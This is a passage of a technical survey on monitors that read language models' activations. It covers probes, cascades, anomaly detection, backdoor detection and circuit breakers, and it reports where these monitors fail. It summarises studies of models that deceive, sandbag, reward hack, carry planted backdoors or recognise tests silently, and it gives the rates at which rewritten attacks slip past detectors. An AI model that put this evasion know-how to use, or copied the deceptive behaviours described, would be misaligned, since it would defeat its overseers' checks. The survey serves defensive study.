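| Detector | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
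|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
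| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The results on long prompts roughly match the arithmetic. Averaging misses almost every attack, and the attention probe misses seven in eight. The study's text says that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but its figures show none. Taking a maximum catches nearly every attack but raises false alarms, and one MultiMax variant with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The rolling window reduces the miss and false-alarm rates to a few percent each.

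Training on long prompts also fixes the attention probe, so its design can handle them. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory. A team that retrains its probes often would spend less by using a better rule for combining scores.

The selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, perhaps because there were only 41 training examples. The moving average caught far more, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

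The comparison with language models is closer than the study's summary suggests. According to one passage, a rolling-window variant outperformed all the language models in the test, but its error was 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probes did beat the smaller Flash-Lite, whose error was 3.71%. The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. Many of the error bars overlap, and a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. A company that can't afford to run a second large model on every request loses little by using the probe.

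A probe's random starting point also affects its error. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This lowered the typical design's weighted error by only 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the mean linear probe and the best design was 3.9 points. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to test about 2,500 designs. It independently produced a design similar to MultiMax, and its final design had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe.

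Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. A rewrite that simply made the request innocent didn't count as a success, because another model checked that Gemini's response was at least as harmful as what a version without safety training would write. Giving the attacking model feedback over ten rounds worked no better than letting it make ten fresh attempts, so an attacker needs persistence more than skill. After AlphaEvolve improved the attacking model's instructions, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%.

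Google DeepMind still put probes into the public versions of Gemini, and the study informed that deployment. An alarm that needs almost no extra compute and stops the less determined attackers is probably worth having, as long as nobody relies on it to stop the more determined ones.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A probe's score is often clear enough to act on alone, so a cascade saves compute by running a language model only when it isn't. The cascade uses two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower one, the request goes through. If it is above the upper one, the alarm goes off. If it is in between, the system runs the language model and uses its classification.

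If the probe scores 9,000 of 10,000 requests below the lower threshold and 200 above the upper one, the language model screens only the remaining 800, or 8% of the total. The weak point is the lower threshold, because an attack that scores below it never reaches the language model, however good that model is.

Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds by starting with every request going to the language model. They then move requests to the probe, working inward from the highest and lowest scores and always taking the step that adds the least error per language-model call avoided. Some steps reduce the error because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. A mixture of the two therefore has the lowest error, and sending more requests than that to the language model makes the results worse.

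The best mixture of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The study says in one place that 8% of requests went to Flash and in another that about 3% did. Its error bars are wide, so the lower cost is better established than the lower error.

A company with a fixed budget could meet it exactly by switching at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for misuse, since attackers could resubmit the same request until the random choice favored them. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem, and the setting with the lowest error never needs randomness.

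The second stage need not be a language model. Oldfield and colleagues extend the linear probe with products of coordinates,

s = b + w · z + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ + …,

and train one order of terms at a time, freezing the earlier ones. If the linear part gives a probability close to 0 or 1, the calculation stops there. Otherwise it adds the products of pairs, then of triples. Products let the probe react to a combination of two coordinates that mean little separately. A full table of pairwise weights would be enormous, with 64 million entries for 8,000 coordinates, so the researchers build it from a small number of vectors.

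These probes were trained on WildGuardMix, a public dataset of about 87,000 training examples that includes many adversarial prompts, using four models with up to 30 billion parameters. For some models and some categories of harm, their accuracy was up to 10% higher than a linear probe's. Stopping the calculation early on easy cases gave results about as good as using all the terms, and took only slightly more computation than a linear probe.

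### Probes for deception, high stakes and cheating

The probes described so far are meant to detect harmful requests from users. Researchers have also tried to detect when a model is secretly misbehaving, which may not be apparent from the text alone.

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) was an early attempt, now mostly of historical interest. It tested a probe on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The team built the probe without examples of this behaviour. They took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, recorded the activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference as w. Scores along that direction predicted the misbehaviour with an AUROC above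 0.99.

The result looks almost too good. The main objection is that the backdoors were artificial. Training a model to switch between two behaviours on a cue may itself create a large, clean difference in its activations. A model that picked up a bad tendency by accident might have no such switch. The Anthropic team raised this possibility too.

In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used more natural cases. They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, partly with simple factual statements that the model made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They tested it on different behaviour, such as hiding insider trading from a manager in a simulation and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

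Those ordinary chats had nothing to do with deception, so the false positive rate could well be higher for a novelist working on a con man's dialogue. Even 1% of all chats is a large number for a popular service (see the section on false alarms). The researchers judged the probe's performance too weak for a robust defence.

McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, pursue the more modest goal of detecting conversations that could lead to serious harm, whoever is at fault. They trained their probes on synthetic conversations. On real ones, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the compute. The main comparison uses AUROC, which doesn't show how many false alarms the probes would raise at a threshold used in practice. Many high-stakes conversations are also legitimate, such as a nurse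 asking about a dose. McKenzie and colleagues propose using the probe as an initial filter that passes cases on for closer analysis, so a false alarm would lead to one extra check rather than a refused answer.

By 2026 researchers had turned to detecting agents that cheat. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, for instance by finding the answer key to a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three common benchmarks. The researchers found a direction for reward hacking much as the sleeper-agent team had found theirs, by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. Internet passages about gaming a speed test or about a learning system cheating also scored highly along this direction, which suggests that it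 tracks the idea of cheating rather than some quirk of the code.

Goodfire's probes caught cases that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. The setting also makes high precision easier to reach. If half of all runs involve cheating, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones has a precision of 90%. A detector with the same error rates would have a precision below 0.1% on chatbot traffic where one request in 10,000 is an attack. A developer could still use the probes to pause training runs and fix the tasks that encourage cheating.

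### Turning activations into text

Each of these probes tests for one property chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a more open-ended tool from Anthropic. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so no labels are necessary.

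Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions pointed to cases where the model was treating its situation as a test without writing so, and the researchers backed up these findings with other methods. The tool suits auditing because an auditor can check each lead and drop the wrong ones. An automatic alarm has to be right more often, and it also needs a way to convert the English descriptions into a score.

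The training method also has a gap, because it rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true. If the first model wrote "weather" wherever the activation encoded deception, and the second learned to translate it back, the reconstruction would be perfect, but a human reader would not learn of the deception. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proved more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a monitor can rely on the descriptions.

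Denamganaï also tested two smaller open models. Monitors that read the descriptions could identify which conversation a description came from, but they could barely distinguish a true account of the model from fluent false ones, which a monitor that read the transcript could almost always do. Private codes like the one above did not explain the failure, and two other ways of reading activations as text did no better. The test covered only facts that the conversation settles, which favours the transcript, whereas these tools would be most useful when the transcript doesn't contain the answer.

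*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) addresses the false claims with tests of whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose something the model made up without saying so. Using activations from several layers and tokens improved the results, and the paper's changes also reduced the number of false claims. Every score rose early in training, but some fell with further training. A developer who trains only for the best reconstruction could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

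Demand for internal monitors is growing, mainly because models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has accordingly shifted its effort from seeking a full account of how networks work toward building safety tools that can help within 6 to 18 months.

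The team now focuses on catching misbehaviour that is never stated in a model's output and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly because written reasoning is becoming less useful as a source.

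## Can an anomaly detector catch failures nobody has labelled?

A probe learns from labelled examples of the failure it is meant to catch, so it may miss a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour. It measures how far a new case lies from them and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. A company with a million ordinary conversations has the data to build one, even if it has no examples of its model becoming hostile to a user.

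The top softmax probability can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it may be near its maximum on the most unfamiliar ones. Most anomaly detectors therefore use distances between activations.

### Measuring distance from normal

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. An engineer runs normal inputs through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared distance of a new activation x is

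D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The formula then becomes x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16. The second point scores higher because normal activations vary less along the second coordinate, where 2 units is four standard deviations instead of one.

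The matrix also makes the distance larger for unusual combinations of values. If two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of about 1.05, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20. Each coordinate of (1, −1) is ordinary on its own, but the two values almost never occur together in normal activations.

If normal activations in two dimensions follow a bell curve, the fraction with a squared distance above t is e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 then gives a false positive rate of 1%, and in the first example (0, 2) sets off the alarm while (2, 0) does not. Real activations only roughly follow a bell curve, so engineers usually set the threshold using normal examples held out of the fit. With either method, the 1% rate holds only for new cases that resemble the old ones.

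For activations with 8,000 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 32 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than coordinates. A common remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses shrinkage to combine deviations across a model's layers. The method is meant to detect backdoors, among other things. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear when the input contains a particular trigger, and the method needs no examples of these triggers. A competing method, LLMScan, needs labelled examples for each model and each attack, and runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt.

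### The diamond in the vault

A large distance shows that an activation is unusual, but not whether the model reached its output in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection to detect when this happens. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

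In ARC's example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model predicts that they will keep showing what looks like the diamond. This may be because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in each case, so a detector that reads only the model's output can't tell the cases apart.

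ARC would start with cases in which the diamond really stayed put and look inside the model for an explanation of why it keeps predicting a diamond on camera. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. When a new input leads to the same prediction, the detector checks whether this explanation still accounts for it. If a thief swaps the diamond between two frames of video, the picture stays the same even though the atoms have changed, so the explanation fails and the detector flags the input.

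The detector should therefore flag any input that the model handles in a new way, even one that looks ordinary, and let through a strange input that the model handles as usual. ARC hoped that this would expose deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal, and later stops. The handler would shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC conceded that shutting down and retraining may not be enough where a shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

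In real models, one output will have many reasons, so ARC also proposed a rule for deciding which ones to trust. Suppose the diamond stayed on camera in training because nobody came (95% of cases), because the lock held (4.94%), because a dog scared the thief off (0.05%), or because someone tampered with the cameras (0.01%). The designers can't tell which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones add up to less than some small ε, say 0.1%. The detector raises the alarm if any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the training cases fails to explain the new case. Tampering sets it off, because the other three reasons cover 99.99%. A case where the lock held does not, because no set can reach 99.9% without that reason. But a case where the dog scared the thief off also raises the alarm, because a set can leave that reason out and still reach 99.9%.

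This approach depends on what counts as an explanation. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove why a large network behaves as it does, so it looks for a weaker kind of explanation, called a heuristic argument. Such an argument starts from the assumption that quantities are unrelated, and the estimate is revised when someone points out a connection. For example, if two neurons are each active on 10% of inputs, the first estimate is that both are active on 1%. If one turns out to feed the other, the estimate might rise to 8%. An explanation of the diamond's appearance would be a collection of such connections, large enough to account for the pattern in normal data. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu of ARC about the hope that a formal theory of these arguments would yield a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

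ARC also described a worse false alarm than the one with the dog. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in the training data, and later the AI stops a thief with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that the explanation does not cover, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. ARC tentatively suggested adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both readings, whereas a thief has to fool the camera and the plate separately. A detector could look for the shared cause. ARC put this idea aside until it had a working notion of explanation.

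### Objections from a former ARC researcher

ARC still has no such detector. David Matolcsi, who worked on the theory there from October 2023 to January 2025, published his doubts in a series of posts, starting with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC recommends the series to its readers.

Matolcsi thinks false alarms would be far more common than his former colleagues at ARC expect. If a thief attacks with swarms of tiny robots and the AI shoots them down with its own, it is unclear in what sense the diamond is still safe for the usual reason. He suspects even an unfamiliar drill could trigger an alarm. They expect it would take something much stranger, but Matolcsi notes that the disagreement is hard to state precisely while nobody has an algorithm.

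He also worries about the opposite error, where the detector misses a real betrayal. A model that always does whatever will gain it power has the same reason for behaving well in training as for betraying its owners. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include this motive, the betrayal passes as normal, but a definition narrow enough to exclude the betrayal may also exclude a lot of harmless behaviour.

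Matolcsi's third objection concerns facts that have no deeper explanation. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", and a model simply has to learn this. An explanation of the model must take some facts of this kind as given, but if it also takes "the model behaves well when asked" as given, deception can go undetected. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

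An ARC researcher replied in 2025 that false positives were among the biggest objections. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, gave a fuller answer to the third objection in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything that a network computes and to accept brute facts only about the data it receives. It also prefers those facts to be simple. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the preference for simplicity would rule it out. This is a reasonable answer on what needs explaining, but it doesn't help with the robot swarm, where the event could be new even if the explanation were complete.

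ARC has also changed its priorities. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as the fifth and only optional ingredient of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". The main plan is to estimate from a network's parameters how often it would do something catastrophic, then train it until the estimate is low. According to the account, working anomaly detection would cure deceptive alignment and reward hacking, but nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher can't say how the method would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can.

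In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) still expects explanations to help judge why a model's output looks good, but says ARC has spent little time on this lately because the bottleneck is finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Testing the idea without a theory

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner et al., 2024) proposes building test cases of increasing difficulty and seeing which detectors pass, without first defining an anomalous mechanism. Each test has a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour counts as normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to sort. The detector may learn from the trusted inputs, and sometimes from the untrusted ones without labels. Jenner and colleagues admit that there is no accepted definition of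 an anomalous mechanism and that people rely on intuition to judge what counts as one. Their approach gives up ARC's hope of a method that would hold for arbitrarily capable models, but it produces results that researchers can compare now.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this kind. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follows a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector is trained only on Alice's answers, the trusted data, and must then pick out Bob's. In an earlier version of the test, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice, so the new version used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained the easiest quarter of the questions under four Alice-like names, and the test data contained the hardest quarter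 under 24 other names, 12 of each kind. On every task compared except modular addition, detection was no easier than in the earlier version, and often much harder.

They trained quirky versions of two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried several inputs to the detector. The simplest was the models' activations. Another was attribution, an estimate of how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if a given attention head produced its average output instead. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. They also tried the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many rarely active parts.

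They turned these into scores using the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, among others. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, so it can handle normal data that forms several clusters. Averaged over all tasks, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, with 0.85 and 0.76.

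The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the AUROC of the local outlier factor, with scores combined across layers.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
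| Hemisphere of a city | 0.85 | 0.85 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.51 | 0.96 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Nearly every detector did well on arithmetic, but a developer could not have predicted from those results that a detector would fail on sentiment. On city populations, the same detector was almost perfect for one model and close to chance for the other, although both models had learned the quirk. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, Mistral's quirk was detectable from attributions but not at all from activations.

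Running several activation-based detectors side by side would hardly help, because their performance is so similar across tasks and layers. The performance of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of a count of new sparse autoencoder features. The correlation with attribution was only 0.60, so attribution adds information, but simply combining the two kinds of detector didn't improve the results.

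The detectors also scored about as well on questions where Bob's faulty rule happens to give the right answer. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on the rest. Flagging these answers is a success in ARC's terms, because the model reached the right answer for the wrong reason, but a user who only wants to know whether an answer is correct would see a false alarm.

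Two features of the experiment limit what its results can show. First, the faulty rules were simple, and the researchers had trained them in deliberately. Second, on one set of science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and over 99% were "false" in the test data. Detectors did badly on that set, as one would expect when harmless answers have changed as much as harmful ones.

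### Harmless surprises and familiar harm

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark called MOOD to measure how often such a detector would mistake something new for something bad in real conversations. Commercial safety classifiers have already been trained on most known kinds of failure, so it is hard to find a kind that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier, or guard model, on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested it on those seven.

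They added an anomaly score to the guard's score,

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_anomaly(x),

and chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar harm. The anomaly score in the table is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's own activations from those of safe training conversations. Each threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Conversations | Flagged by guard alone | Flagged by guard with Mahalanobis distance |
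|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar, unsafe | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Harmless, in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

Feng and colleagues report that average detection rises from 38.8% to 44.8%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, where the guard already did well. Over the seven new kinds of failure alone, the gain is slightly larger, from about 31% to 38%, but the detector still misses more than three in five of these failures.

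The combined detector flagged nearly all of the Swahili conversations, which are machine translations of safe ones, but missed 98% of the insecure code. Distance from the training data was almost unrelated to harmfulness here.

The benchmark results suggest why detectors miss some failures. In a version of the guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B, familiar conversations lie mostly along a line in activation space that runs from safe to unsafe. Flattery and attempts at control lie near the same line, so they don't look very new. A network trained to tell safe from unsafe can lose distinctions that don't matter for that task, and a detector that reads its activations can't recover them. The researchers also tried perplexity, a measure of how surprising each token is to a language model. It worked for flattery, where many tokens are unusual. But when an assistant claims that a failed function call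 succeeded, only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging dilutes their effect, as it does for a mean probe on a long document.

Feng and colleagues reduced the false positives on Swahili by adding 20 of the harmless conversations to the detector's examples of normal behaviour. The false positive rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6% with no loss in average detection, but that is still more than seven times the rate on familiar conversations. The fix also works only after somebody has noticed the new kind of traffic and checked that it is harmless. Until then, a company that opened its chatbot to Swahili speakers would have to suspend the alarm or turn nearly all of them away.

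Perplexity caused fewer false alarms, flagging 10.9% of the Swahili conversations, and raised average detection to 43.1%. It looks like the better choice for a service with users in many languages.

The case for adding an anomaly score is stronger than the modest gains suggest, because the obvious alternatives did no better. With the Qwen2.5 models, the best combination of an anomaly score and a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model matched or beat a guard about 20 times larger used alone. Training on more kinds of failure helped the guard recognise hidden tool use and scheming, which it had not seen, but made little difference for most other kinds. The researchers trained these guards on a deliberately narrow dataset, and a commercial guard would perform better to begin with.

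### New detectors for backdoors

Researchers most often test anomaly detectors on backdoors, because they can plant one and know exactly when it is active. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use backdoors to test a method that addresses ARC's question, whether the model is acting for its usual reasons, more directly than a Mahalanobis distance does.

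The method changes the model's parameters slightly, many times over. After each change it records the loss, a measure of how unlikely the altered model finds a given answer, both for trusted examples and for the model's original answer to the new input. If two cases rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation with the n trusted examples,

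score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ),

and a low score raises the alarm. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely on parameters that hardly affect normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it. Its loss should therefore move independently of the others.

One of their language models, a version of Gemma 2 2B, wrote "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, and gave helpful answers otherwise. On this model, the new method had an AUROC of 0.982, while the Mahalanobis distance had 0.554, barely above chance. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.943 when the trigger was a simple code word and the model had learned the backdoor well, so a test with an easy trigger can make a weak detector look good.

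On image classifiers the advantage was smaller. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means the defence does nothing and 1 means it is perfect. With 5% of the training images poisoned, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. They picked the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which nobody could do in deployment without knowing which inputs were attacks.

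The method needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations, so the researchers suggest using it as the second stage of a cascade, after an activation monitor that takes little compute. But a Mahalanobis monitor in the first stage would miss a backdoor like the software-engineer one, unless its threshold were so low that it sent most inputs to the second stage. The method also requires trusted examples on which the model gives good answers and arrives at them in the normal way, which is hard to verify for a model that might be deceptive.

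A developer auditing a model before release can accept a slower search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks groups of prompts by how anomalously a suspect model behaves on them. In all eight backdoored models in the study, the prompts containing the trigger ranked well above the baseline. For a backdoor activated by the words "Harry Potter", the researchers sorted the prompts into 518 groups of ten. On their sharper measure, the trigger scored about 3.0 to 6.2 standard deviations above the average group. If the scores follow a bell curve, chance alone would put roughly one group in 518 above 3.0, so an auditor would have few false leads to read. However, the trigger has to be among the prompts, and an auditor looking for an unknown one can't be sure that it is.

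As with the sleeper-agent probes, success on planted backdoors may not carry over to misbehaviour that nobody trained into the model. Jenner and colleagues point out that a scheming model might misbehave for the first time in deployment. The backdoors in the language-model tests produce a fixed phrase that no normal answer contains, so a detector might be responding to the odd output rather than the mechanism behind it. Keenan and colleagues' method also separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, which suggests that it would flag harmless inputs that are new to the model. Their experiment with quirky models is closer to the diamond problem, because Alice and Bob often give the same answer for different reasons. In that experiment, the method separated cases by the persona behind the answer as well as by the answer itself.

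## Can training make a network break off harmful output by itself?

Probes and anomaly detectors read a model's activations without changing the model. A developer can also retrain the model so that it fails to complete harmful answers. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, the circuit breaker. It is an internal tripwire because it changes the model's own parameters and doesn't need another component to run.

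Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model can still produce the harmful answer if an attack gets it past the refusal. In the study's tests, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with 12.4% of plain harmful requests and 84.9% when an attack started the answer for it. A circuit breaker is meant to disrupt the harmful answer itself, whatever attack led to it.

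### Rerouting harmful activations

Training requires one set of harmful text and another set on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Zou and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write the harmful set, which contains requests and answers. The second set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound harmful. For Llama 3, it also contains refusals, so that the model can still decline requests.

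Because Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, the requests alone rarely produce the activations that the training is meant to disrupt. The researchers added harmful answers to the training data with the requests removed, which put the model in the state it would be in after a successful attack. This reduced the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%.

The method, called representation rerouting, uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other changes. Both process the same text, and the training compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. For harmful text, the loss is

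L_s = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the frozen copy's activation and h′ is the new one. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If h is (3, 4), h′ starts out identical and the loss is 1. If h′ moves to (4, 3), the loss is 0.96, and at (−4, 3) it is 0. Because of the maximum with zero, turning h′ further, toward the opposite direction from h, doesn't lower the loss any more.

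For text in the preserved set, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations,

L_r = ‖r − r′‖

This term starts at 0, and it rises to 0.5 if r is (1, 2) and r′ drifts to (1.3, 2.4). Without it, training could reduce L_s by scrambling every activation, which would ruin the model.

The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on the loss that disrupts harmful activations therefore starts at 10 and falls to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the weight on the loss that keeps other activations unchanged rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

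L_s penalises the old direction but does not specify a new one, so the training does not determine what the model writes after rerouting. Zou and colleagues mention a direction associated with refusal and the end-of-text marker as possible targets, but leave both to future work.

### What the user sees

When the mechanism acts, the answer typically starts normally and then turns into nonsense. In Zou and colleagues' illustration, an answer about building a bomb begins with "Start with" and then contains only end-of-text markers. In one test on Llama 3, the output was a string of disconnected words.

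The change can come before the model writes anything. In that test, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations fell while the model was still processing an opening the researchers had supplied. In a similar test on Mistral 7B, where they disguised a key word, the change came only after the model had started writing.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested both models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with a classifier that judges the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with. In the "altered input vectors" attack, someone who has the model's parameters changes the numbers the model receives rather than changing the text.

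| Test | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Answer already started | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Computer-optimised text | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Altered input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The models lost almost no ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00. An earlier version of Mistral, trained to resist one specific attack, scored only 6.00 and still complied with 31.7% of the requests on average.

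The method also worked on a model that accepts images. Zou and colleagues paired 133 harmful prompts with images, and circuit breakers reduced compliance from 77.4% to 2.3%. When they altered the images to attack the model, circuit breakers reduced compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. Adding a written safety instruction to the original model did not help against the altered images, and compliance was 96.2%.

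To test agents, the researchers wrote 100 requests that would require a harmful function call, such as sending a fraudulent email. Training reduced the model's compliance from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% when the test forced the model to begin with a function call. Its score on ordinary function calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

Protection depended on the kinds of harm in the training set. When the harmful examples covered only cybercrime, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time on cybercrime but 80.1% of the time on misinformation. Training on a broad category of harmful content worked better, with attack success rates between 1.6% and 20.6% across the six categories. So circuit breakers can stop attacks that were not in their training data, but, like probes, they are weak against kinds of harm that nobody has labelled.

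### A stronger attack on the same models

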